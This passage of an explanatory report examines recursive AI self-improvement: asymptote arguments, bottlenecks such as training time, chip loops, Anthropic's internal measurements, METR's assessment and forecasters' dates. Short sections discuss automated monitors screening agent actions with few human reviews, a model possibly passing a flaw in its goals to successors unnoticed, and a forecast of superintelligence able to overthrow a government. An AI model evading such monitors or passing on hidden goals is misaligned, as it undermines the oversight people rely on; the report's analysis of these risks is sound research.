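The size of the gains therefore matters surprisingly little. If the rounds shorten fast enough, adding even one point per round produces an asymptote, but otherwise no gain is large enough. Ord illustrates this with two extreme cases, which are easier to compare with dates.

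In one case, round n takes 1/n of a year and multiplies ability by 2ᴬ, where A is ability at the start of the round. Starting from 1, ability rises to 2, then 8, then 2,048. The fourth round ends just over two years after the start and raises it to a 620-digit number. But 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no finite total, so there is no asymptote. In the other case, round n takes 1/n^1.01 of a year and adds only 1/n to ability. The rounds take about 100.6 years in total, so there is an asymptote at that date, but ability rises by only about 69 points in the first fifty years. The existence of an asymptote is therefore a poor test of whether progress would be dangerously fast.

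It is hard to detect whether growth is heading for an asymptote, a date at which ability would become infinite. If an AI's ability grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 the next and 30 the month after, economists' usual equation would suggest an asymptote. But if this pattern continued, ability would be about 310 times its starting level after a year and would remain finite at every later date. Ord concludes that no measurement over a limited period can show whether there is an asymptote, because that depends on what happens in all later rounds. He suggests governments might require frontier companies to report their generation times.

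Some measures of ability could even become infinite without anything dramatic happening. An AI that stops making mistakes on a set of tasks has an infinite average time between mistakes, but its percentage correct is only 100. Ord gives the same warning about METR's time horizon. An AI could complete tasks of any length on METR's test and still lack abilities the test does not cover.

### Rounds that halve, with and without a floor

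The classic example of shrinking rounds comes from the AI researcher Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*. In Ord's simplified version, AI does the research that makes computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI researchers then run on the faster computers and think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes half a year. The total is

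2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

Solomonoff's own model is more gradual and depends on spending. He assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years, and that adding as many artificial computer scientists as there were human ones would cut the halving time to two years. If a year's spending at the starting prices buys an artificial workforce as large as the human one, the model reaches its asymptote, where the equations go to infinity, after 4.6 years. With a workforce a tenth as large, this takes 11.1 years, and with one a hundredth as large, 21.5. A budget a hundred times smaller thus makes the wait less than five times as long. Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity, which he took as a sign that the equations would break down, but he thought a hundredfold growth in the scientific workforce very likely.

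Yudkowsky used the halving series in 1996, and the blog post *Eliezer S Yudkowsky and Singularity* quotes his estimate of 2021. The series starts only when AI matches human researchers, and he had to guess when that would be.

Now suppose that no round can take less than three months.

| Doubling | Time it takes with no floor | Time it takes with a three-month floor | Years from the start, with the floor |
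|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1st | 2 years | 2 years | 2 |
| 2nd | 1 year | 1 year | 3 |
| 3rd | 6 months | 6 months | 3.5 |
| 4th | 3 months | 3 months | 3.75 |
| 5th | 6.5 weeks | 3 months | 4 |
| 10th | 1.4 days | 3 months | 5.25 |
| 20th | 2 minutes | 3 months | 7.75 |

The three-month floor doesn't affect the first four doublings, which take 3.75 years. After that, speed doubles every three months. At the end of the fourth year, when the original series would reach infinity, the computers are 32 times faster than at the start. They keep getting sixteen times faster every year, but their speed never becomes infinite.

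Ord expects AI progress to speed up while automation shortens the rounds, settle at a high but steady percentage rate when they cannot get any shorter, and finally slow as the room for improvement runs out. He does not find this reassuring, because if automation made research ten times faster and then had no further effect, each year would still bring as much progress as ten years did before.

### What stops a round from getting shorter

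Some loops are already very short. Karpathy's autoresearch tests a change in five minutes, and the Darwin Gödel Machine averaged about four hours per pass. But each loop changes one part of a system, and Ord expects such gains to run out soon if the rest stays the same. A round that produces a new frontier model also has much slower stages.

Training is the most obvious delay. In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson estimated that training a leading model takes about three months. A company with a more efficient training method can produce an equally good model sooner, but it then gives up the better model that method could have produced in the full three months. Training also needs suitable data. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that once AI passes human level,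 it will have to create better data than people ever have, which would slow the loop but not stop it.

Experiments and tests also take time. A developer may not know whether a model is better at week-long research projects until the model has worked on one for a while. People may then have to judge its work, as the reviewers did in the shadow evaluations. Human review is already a bottleneck for AI-written code. A company could avoid that delay by skipping the review, but it would lose one of its main chances to notice a flaw before the next round.

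Amdahl's law shows how much the slow stages matter. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl formulated the idea in 1967 to explain why adding processors to a computer speeds it up less than one might hope. If a fraction p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If half the work becomes instantaneous, the whole job is only twice as fast, because the other half takes as long as before. If 90 per cent of the work becomes instantaneous, the job is 10 times as fast, but if that 90 per cent is only done ten times as fast, the job is 5.3 times as fast.

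In a hypothetical example, a round takes twelve months, with five for ideas and programming, two for small experiments, three for training, and two for testing and review. An AI that does the ideas and programming a hundred times faster shortens the round to just over seven months, making it 1.7 times faster. If experiments also shrink to two weeks, training to one month, and testing and review to two weeks, the round takes about two months, nearly six times faster than the original. Speeding up the ideas and programming even more would then save less than two days per round.

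Amdahl's law assumes that the work stays the same, but a capable AI might change it. It could replace some experiments with better predictions, or make each round's gain larger. Companies can also overlap rounds by designing the next model while the current one is in training. This lets them release models more often without shortening the generation time. If a company starts a six-month round every month, it will have a new model every month, but each will be the work of an AI from six months earlier. The interval between releases can therefore make the loop look faster than it is.

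Davidson estimated how much training delays an explosion. His best guess, ignoring training, was that software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. To double the pace of the whole round, a company must also halve the training time, which requires a sixth doubling, so acceleration takes about 20 per cent longer. In an extreme scenario where one software doubling would otherwise be enough, training raises the requirement to two, a much larger proportional increase.

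That calculation assumes companies shorten their training runs gradually as research speeds up. Davidson also modelled AI suddenly taking over all the research while training runs are still long. The table gives the number of months from that point until the model reaches its asymptote.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First training run of 30 days | First training run of 100 days |
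|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Davidson concluded that with 100-day training runs, an explosion is unlikely to finish in less than ten months. In his model, the AI is retrained continuously, with no minimum round length. Ord's theorem implies that a minimum would remove the asymptotes, so the figures are better read as rough times until progress becomes very fast.

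Davidson acknowledges that an AI can be improved without training another from scratch, by changing its scaffold, training it further or running it more efficiently. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites Epoch AI's estimate that selected improvements of this sort each raise performance as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would. A series of such improvements could produce large gains quickly, but the underlying trained model would eventually limit them.

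### Software, chip design and chip production

Rounds can also improve the chips that AI runs on. In the same work, Davidson, Rose Hadshar and the philosopher William MacAskill distinguish three loops. In the software loop, AI improves its own training and use. In the chip technology loop, it designs better chips and better ways to make them. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chips, along with the factories and machines that make them.

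| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it would accelerate by itself | Room to increase effective compute |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Software | Training a model, about three months | 50% | 10¹²-fold |
| Chip technology | Refitting factories and making the chips, many months | 65% | 10⁶-fold |
| Chip production | Building factories, years | 80% | 10⁵-fold on Earth |

The chances are rough judgements that leave out regulation, war and other human obstacles. They suggest that the fastest loop is the least likely to keep accelerating. In chip production, twice as many robots can build roughly twice as many robots and factories if raw materials do not run short, so it is easier to see how growth would sustain itself. But a production round could take years, at least at first.

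Forethought expects AI to take over the loops in the order the table lists them. AI companies have direct access to records of their own research, and software experiments need no factory. Much knowledge about making chips passes from expert to apprentice, so less of it is available as training data. Automating production would also require advanced robots, which have improved relatively slowly.

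The delays might shrink as AI improved. Davidson and his co-authors think effective compute could conceivably double in about a day eventually. It had been doubling roughly every three months before they wrote. As evidence of how fast chip production could grow, they point out that fruit flies, brains included, can double their numbers in days. They admit that, unlike a chip, a fly's brain cannot run many different kinds of software. Flies also reproduce using food they find around them, while a chip factory depends on suppliers all over the world, so the comparison doesn't help much in estimating how fast people or robots could build a factory.

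The three loops could combine in several ways. In one scenario that Davidson and his co-authors find plausible, a rapid software explosion slows after roughly a thousandfold gain, and further progress then requires a much longer wait for better chips and more factories. They think analysts have paid too little attention to cases like this, in which far superhuman AI arrives only after a long industrial expansion.

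### What AI does in chip design today

AI has already begun to shorten one stage of the chip loop. In June 2026, OpenAI (2026) and the chip company Broadcom unveiled Jalapeño, a chip for running trained models. They took nine months to go from initial design to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory. This stage usually takes two to three years for such a chip, according to HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip*.

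The rest of the process did not speed up as much. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, date the tape-out to November 2025 and expect most of the production in late 2027. The whole process would have taken about 54 months with the usual two and a half years of design, but takes 33 with nine months. Design was more than three times faster and the whole process about 1.6 times faster, much as Amdahl's law predicts. Shan et al. also count about 16 months from the first hiring to tape-out, and using that figure instead of nine months would reduce the overall speed-up to about 1.4 times.

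Only part of this speed-up is due to AI. OpenAI says its models accelerated "parts of the design and optimization process", but it also credits Broadcom's expertise and close cooperation between its own hardware and software engineers. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom built Jalapeño inference processor* says it is unclear how extensively the companies used AI. The published gains are useful but modest. According to figures OpenAI gave Shan and colleagues, AI helped reduce the area of two kinds of calculating circuit by 8 and 10 per cent.

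AI made a clearer difference in programming the finished chip. Engineers using OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, got three more models running well on the chip within two months, according to the company's August paper, *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026). For selected parts of one model, AI-written routines ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than those written by human experts. Programmers can test a new routine on a chip they already have, without the manufacturing delay that a new circuit involves.

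OpenAI's models did help to design Jalapeño, which will run later models. The company is short of electricity for its data centres, so work done per watt limits how many copies of an AI it can run. At peak output, Jalapeño does 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as the commercial systems in OpenAI's comparison. But those systems were from Nvidia's previous generation, and Shan and his co-authors found that the newer one produces about as much output per dollar as Jalapeño. Even a twofold gain over a round of nearly three years would be small compared with the yearly gains in AI software. OpenAI is already developing two further generations, so later chips should arrive at shorter intervals.

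Other chip designers can now buy similar help. *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (Downing, 2026) reports that Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, which sell chip-design software, all offer AI agents but still rely on their older tools for the final checks. Synopsys planned to make Autopilot, a platform with seven specialised agents, generally available by the end of 2026 (Downing, 2026, *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*). These agents take over more of the design work, but they do not speed up chip manufacturing.

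### The speed of the loop and the speed of the world

A fast loop inside an AI company might not change the rest of the world at the same pace. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview with Rob Wiblin, Ord compares a new superintelligence to an exceptionally bright graduate. The AI might be more intelligent than any human but still lack the experience, contacts and trust to run a large company. He thinks it might need six months to twenty years to become competent in senior jobs, depending on the job. Many copies could pool their experience, but they couldn't learn from a once-a-decade crisis until one happened.

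This delay matters less for AI research than for most other work. A model can learn a lot about training models from experiments in a data centre, without winning over customers or waiting for a recession. The software loop could therefore progress much faster than the wider economy changes, and outsiders might see little sign of it in employment or economic growth.

The same gap creates a problem for governments. Solomonoff imagined a scientific workforce a hundred times larger presenting people with a century of inventions, from the aeroplane to the digital computer, in one year. He noted that societies had handled nuclear energy poorly even with decades to think about it. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly points out that people designed institutions for much slower change, and that these institutions often rely on long deliberation and trial and error.

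Unlike software, chip production cannot move much faster than the outside world allows. Building a factory takes land, electricity, minerals and equipment from many countries, and governments can refuse permission or stop exports. If a lack of chips stalls the software loop, progress would depend on how quickly AI can design and how quickly people let AI and robots build.

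## What has been measured inside AI companies

A fast software loop could leave few traces in the wider economy, so the best evidence of one comes from inside the companies that might be running it. Anthropic has published figures on its code, its employees' impressions and the share of its research that Claude leads, and in 2026 it let METR study its internal data for eleven weeks. The results range from a 45-fold rise in code to a roughly twofold rise in the pace of model improvement, which comes closest to measuring the loop itself. They can all be true because they measure different things.

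### Claude's share of the code

In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, up from the low single digits before the company introduced its programming agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) reports a share of over 90 per cent for September 2026, based on a securities filing. Part of the rise since May may come from a change of measure. The May figure covers only lines that went into production, and Anthropic's leaders were already estimating 90 per cent or more with scripts and experimental code included.

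Engineers also produce much more code than they used to. The number of lines merged per engineer per day stayed level from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If Claude had written only 80 per cent of that, each engineer would have typed 1.6 times as much as in 2024 while also directing Claude, so Claude's true share is probably higher. Anthropic says its method misses some of Claude's code, and that the other 20 per cent includes files that other software generates automatically.

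The filing puts lines of code in the third quarter at more than 45 times the 2024 level. If research sped up in proportion to lines of code, Anthropic's research would have become more than five times faster from one quarter to the next, and none of the other evidence shows a speedup close to that. The figures for the two quarters may also count different kinds of code.

Lines of code overstate progress partly because AI makes it easy to do work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's developer interface by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes presumably helped customers, but they did not advance work on the next model by four years. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in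 productivity.

Claude's code has improved. Many employees thought it was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by spring 2026. On the most open-ended programming tasks, Claude succeeded without correction in 76 per cent of sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. But another Claude model judged those sessions, and the mix of tasks changes from month to month.

### From lines of code to research speed

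Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out how much faster Anthropic's researchers would have to be to produce eight times as much code. He treats a researcher's output as a combination of code and everything else, such as planning experiments and interpreting results:

output = code^α × other work^(1−α)

Here α is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI, which Kwa takes to be about half. If AI helps only with code, the amount of other work stays the same, and output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

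Kwa also considered what happens if researchers change how they divide their time. The result then depends on how easily code can replace other work, which he measures as the elasticity of substitution between the two. The table follows from his equations.

| Elasticity between coding and other work | Gain in code per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Gain in researcher's output |
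|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 23-fold | 17% | 2.7-fold |
| 1 | 8-fold | 50% | 2.8-fold |
| 2 | 4.8-fold | 83% | 2.9-fold |

The final column hardly changes because two effects offset each other. If extra code is of little use without extra thinking, researchers spend less time coding, so the eightfold rise implies that AI made each hour of coding far more productive. If code can easily replace other work, researchers code for most of the day, and a much smaller gain per hour is enough to explain the rise.

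The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it was in 2024. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers who could use AI wrote more lines per task, plausibly 1.2 to 2.6 times as many. Adjusting for a factor of 1.8 reduces the eightfold rise to about 4.4-fold, and the simple formula then makes researchers 2.1 times as productive. Nate Rush, a colleague of Kwa's, suggested that Claude might write 1.5 times as many lines as necessary and that half of the rest might be nearly worthless, which would reduce the productivity figure to about 1.6. Kwa's own central estimate is about 2.5.

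Even this estimate covers only how fast people work, and research also needs chips. In a formula that Kwa takes from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, research speed is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If compute stays the same, researchers who work 2.8 times as fast make research only 1.8 times as fast. To double the speed of research, they would have to work 3.5 times as fast.

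### What employees report

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 employees from its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with what they would have produced without AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

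People can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. In METR's early 2025 trial, open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but it had slowed them down by about 20 per cent. METR reported a year later that newer models probably do speed developers up, but by then its trials had become less reliable. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if METR told them to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If developers abandon the tasks on which AI would have helped most, the comparison understates AI's benefit.

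METR also objected to Anthropic's use of a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report. Anthropic argued in the report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. In a review published in May, METR (2026) judged that the survey provided little evidence for this because of its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. It added that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

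By October, employees were reporting much larger gains. In informal Slack polls, they voted with emoji on how much faster the best internal model made them at their own work. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the average answer was about 12 times. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even if every answer was accurate, the models would not necessarily have improved 12 times faster, because experiments still take time to run.

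### How much of the research Claude leads

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed a more systematic approach, in which companies would report how much of their research AI performs, how well they oversee it, and how they divide their compute.

*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic rated how automated its own research was. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at the finest level. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated how automated they were. Epoch AI devised the scale, which runs from 0 for work without AI to 5 for work that AI does without human involvement.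 At level 4, AI does most of a task from high-level instructions and people only supervise.

By this measure, Claude led about 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It either led or collaborated with people on more than 90 per cent of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

A Claude model is not an independent judge of Claude. The written records it sees may also be incomplete, because a researcher who drops a project after a conversation leaves less evidence than one who asks Claude for code. The steep rise depends partly on where the scale's cutoffs are. If Claude was just short of leading many kinds of work in the spring, a modest improvement could have been enough for it to lead all of them by August.

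The share also doesn't translate directly into speed. If 26 per cent of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, Amdahl's law gives a speed-up of only 1.35 times. The actual gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, because people still have to supervise the work it leads.

According to the same publication, people check little of this activity themselves. An automatic monitor examined more than a billion agent decisions in August and blocked about one action in 47,000. Another flags around 100,000 transcripts a week, and only the 50 or so with the highest priority go to human reviewers. These monitors look for dangerous behaviour, so their results do not measure the quality of the research.

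### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the strongest public evidence because it measures how quickly the models themselves improved, and because outsiders did the analysis. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October, took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and included about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

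Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training and compute, headcounts, staff surveys, its own analyses of how much AI was speeding up research, and forecasts for a future model. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but METR got better access than it had expected. METR did not ask for or receive permission to try the unreleased models.

The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score from many benchmarks. METR found that this score rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

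This result depends partly on unreleased models. METR dated each by the day it became available to most Anthropic employees, which put it on the same timeline as the released ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could be explained by a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview, followed by progress at the old rate. The newer internal models make a lasting change in the rate more plausible, and they raise the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9.

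| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---:|
| Main analysis | 1.9 |
| Main analysis, 95 per cent confidence interval | 1.5–2.8 |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1–2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range in the next row comes largely from different assumptions about how the difficulty of test tasks is distributed, and METR found most of these fit the data about equally well. If the true value were 1.1, there would be almost nothing to explain. Anthropic also had a relatively slow period before late 2025, which may make the later rise look steeper than it was.

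METR offers two explanations for the drop to 1.4 when the data include other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which could exaggerate the later acceleration. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models, in which case the lower figure is weaker evidence of Anthropic's real progress.

METR's overall judgement also drew on non-public evidence. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and said that a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them. This applies only to well-specified tasks, a condition that Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) leaves out of its summary. The condition matters a good deal because METR's tests later in November found models much less reliable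 at work such as designing useful evaluations.

All of these figures describe one company. Mowshowitz thinks METR's result is consistent with what OpenAI has said about its own work, but a company's general statements are much weaker evidence than eleven weeks with its data. OpenAI's published results for its Jalapeño chip cover individual pieces of work, not the pace of its research as a whole.

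### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

A company can improve its models faster without any help from AI, by hiring more people, buying more chips or having a good idea. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. It thinks factors besides AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, and it tentatively puts AI's share at 80 per cent. Progress was then 1.9 times as fast as before, so on the simplest reading AI would be responsible for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, and progress without it would be about 1.2 times as fast as before.

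This estimate is subjective, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about the answer. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. Epoch AI found signs that progress across the industry had sped up before METR's study began, and linked the speedup to reasoning models, which human researchers developed.

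Tadepalli (2026) raises a more specific objection in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. METR ruled out compute for training the models, but researchers also use chips to test ideas, and a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips for experiments. Once that extra compute is counted, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half.

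Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's formula, though the conclusion does not depend on its exact form. If AI multiplies research labour by x and the company also multiplies experimental compute by x, research speeds up by x^0.55 × x^0.45, which is x. In proportional terms, labour accounts for 55 per cent of that gain and compute for 45 per cent. Multiplying METR's 80 per cent by labour's share attributes about 44 per cent to AI.

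METR's attribution still holds in one sense if Anthropic bought the extra chips because AI had made them more useful. There would then have been less acceleration without AI, so AI could fairly count as the cause of both parts. But the distinction matters for a bootloader scenario, because the loop's software cannot supply its own chips. If chip supply stopped growing, the 45 per cent would disappear. Tadepalli concludes that limits on research compute would be an effective form of regulation.

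Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the doubling is more striking than it sounds. Overall progress comes from both larger training runs and better methods. If each used to contribute half, and training runs keep growing at the old rate, methods must improve three times as fast for the overall rate to double. If methods used to contribute two-thirds, they must improve two and a half times as fast.

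Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the compute for experiments does not grow faster, a threefold gain requires nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty in METR's figures, Cotra puts the range at about four to nine times. She raises her rough estimate to ten because a year of faster progress has used up easy ideas sooner, so researchers need still more help to maintain the new pace. She compares this to a time warp in which every researcher experiences ten days for each day outside.

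Cotra notes that this is surprisingly close to the average of 12 in the Slack polls. Small changes in the assumptions would change her figure a lot, which makes the agreement less impressive. For example, if Anthropic also doubled its experimental compute relative to the old trend, the nine in the calculation would fall to 4.5. Kwa's estimate of about 2.5 is lower still, but it covers only help with coding, from models available several months earlier.

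### The evidence Anthropic removed

METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could point out where a redaction mattered and describe some of the missing evidence in general terms, but it acknowledged that readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

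Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the redacted material was commercially sensitive. That is plausible, since a competitor could use a detailed account of what had made research faster. It also means that companies have the most reason to withhold the best evidence of how AI speeds up AI research.

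Even the full data might not settle the question. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain how to combine it. But with the data, other researchers could at least have tested whether treating experimental compute differently changes the 80 per cent figure.

The redactions especially affect the discussion of bottlenecks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found nothing obvious that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Readers therefore cannot tell, for example, how METR weighed a shortage of chips for large experiments, which would slow research only after faster programming had made chips the scarcer resource.

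METR had no obvious reason to exaggerate, and Mowshowitz notes that its team had not expected substantial acceleration. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during the year. The evidence deserves some weight, even though part of it is secret, because it changed the minds of people who had expected less.

### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra's description of the version in force since July 2026, the company meets this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause.

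Anthropic said in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, which was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the overall speed-up might plausibly have exceeded 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

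In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold. Anthropic kept its "low" rating for automated research, but with less conviction, because its best task-based tests had become too easy for the models, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report.

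In early November, Anthropic warned in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra read METR's assessment a few days later and thought the company had already met it. Anthropic confirmed in an amended filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

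Anthropic's wording and METR's result do not necessarily conflict, because they use different baselines. METR compared the past year with average progress since March 2024, including the slow stretch, while the policy uses the fastest sustained rate before AI had much effect. If that rate was 20 per cent above METR's average, a 1.9-fold speed-up on METR's measure would be only about 1.6-fold on the policy's. Anthropic could then have been below the threshold on past progress and still have expected to pass it.

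### Which premises the figures bear on

The figures on code and automation support the premise that people can build a seed system, because they show AI taking over the work of an AI laboratory. But Claude did none of the measured work at level 5 in August, and a system that designed its successor without people would need to do nearly all of it at that level. Employees interviewed by METR described early signs of more autonomous work in some parts of model training.

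The company-wide figures are of little use for judging whether AI can supply the ideas. The same index would rise if a researcher tested ten of her own ideas in the time it used to take to test one, or if a model thought of a better idea than hers. Claude's suggestions for the next step in a research session and the weak-to-strong agents' experiments are more direct evidence, though on a much smaller scale.

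METR's result is most relevant to the size of the gains from one round to the next, but it isn't enough to determine whether those gains are growing. A ratio of 1.9 between two periods could reflect a single step up to a faster, constant rate. Cotra's argument helps somewhat, because if ideas keep getting harder to find, a one-off improvement in AI assistance should produce a burst of progress that then fades. A pace that holds for a year therefore suggests that the assistance kept improving, as a self-reinforcing loop would require. But a steady increase in chips for experiments could also have sustained that pace. Estimating the returns to research on fixed hardware would require knowing how much experimental compute Anthropic used over that year.

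A doubled pace also does not imply that each round takes half as long, since each model could instead be a bigger improvement on the last. The dates when employees gained access to new models would help to distinguish these possibilities. But companies work on several generations at once, so those dates would have to be matched with records of which model did the research for which successor.

These measurements cover almost nothing about the evaluator or the successor's goals. People chose the benchmarks in METR's index, and the tasks have answers that someone already knew how to grade. Claude carries out the research work Anthropic gives it, which is some evidence that it is willing to do such work when the company gives the instructions. But the index would rise just as fast if each model passed on a flaw in its goals to the next, as long as the flaw did not lower its scores.

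## When forecasters expect it, and why they disagree

On 5 November 2026, METR published its estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and within days several forecasters moved their predicted dates earlier. Some now expect AI to take over AI research in 2027, while others expect full automation around 2040. They disagree less than these dates suggest, because they are often forecasting different events.

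### Three events under one name

AI companies disagree about what recursive self-improvement is, according to *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026), an Associated Press article published by Fortune. Some use the term whenever AI helps make a better model, and others only when the process needs no people. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the AP that in the looser sense it has been going on for years, because people use each generation of models to write code for the next.

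Forecasts usually concern one of three events:

- AI does most AI research, while people still choose problems and approve results.
- An AI builds its successor with no human involved, as in a bootloader scenario.
- The successors improve so quickly that AI soon surpasses every human expert, which is an intelligence explosion.

Either of the first two could happen without leading to the next.

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit, defines its milestones by what an AI company would choose. According to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), an "automated coder" exists once the company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. A "superhuman AI researcher" exists once the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The second milestone is stricter than building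 a successor unaided, because an AI might do that and still be slower than a good human team.

### The forecasts side by side

In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a date for when an AI would build its own successor, in issue 455 of his newsletter, *Import AI*. More forecasts followed in November. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) gave the AI Futures Project's new dates. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, announced that he had changed his mind in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026). He then brought together Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind for *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports the estimate that Christiano, a safety researcher,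 gave on the same podcast.

| Forecaster | Event | Date | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark | A frontier model trains its successor with no human involved | 2027 | 30% |
| Clark | The same | By the end of 2028 | 60% or more |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | During 2027 | "Likely" |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | Before 2028 | 35–65% |
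| Kokotajlo | Full automation of AI research | During 2027 | Slightly over 50% |
| Kokotajlo | An explosion produces AI better than any human expert | Before 2029 | Over 50% |
| Erdil | The same | Before 2029 | About 20% |
| Erdil | Full automation | 2040 | 50% (median) |
| Patel | AI as good as the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years | None given |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 | None given |
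| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | Within a year | 1 in 3 |

Some of these forecasts are conditional. Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much, and Christiano assumes no slowing at all. If governments or companies might step in, both events are less likely than these forecasts suggest. That possibility concerns the premise about willingness, which the forecasts mostly leave out.

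### Clark's case, and what a miss would mean

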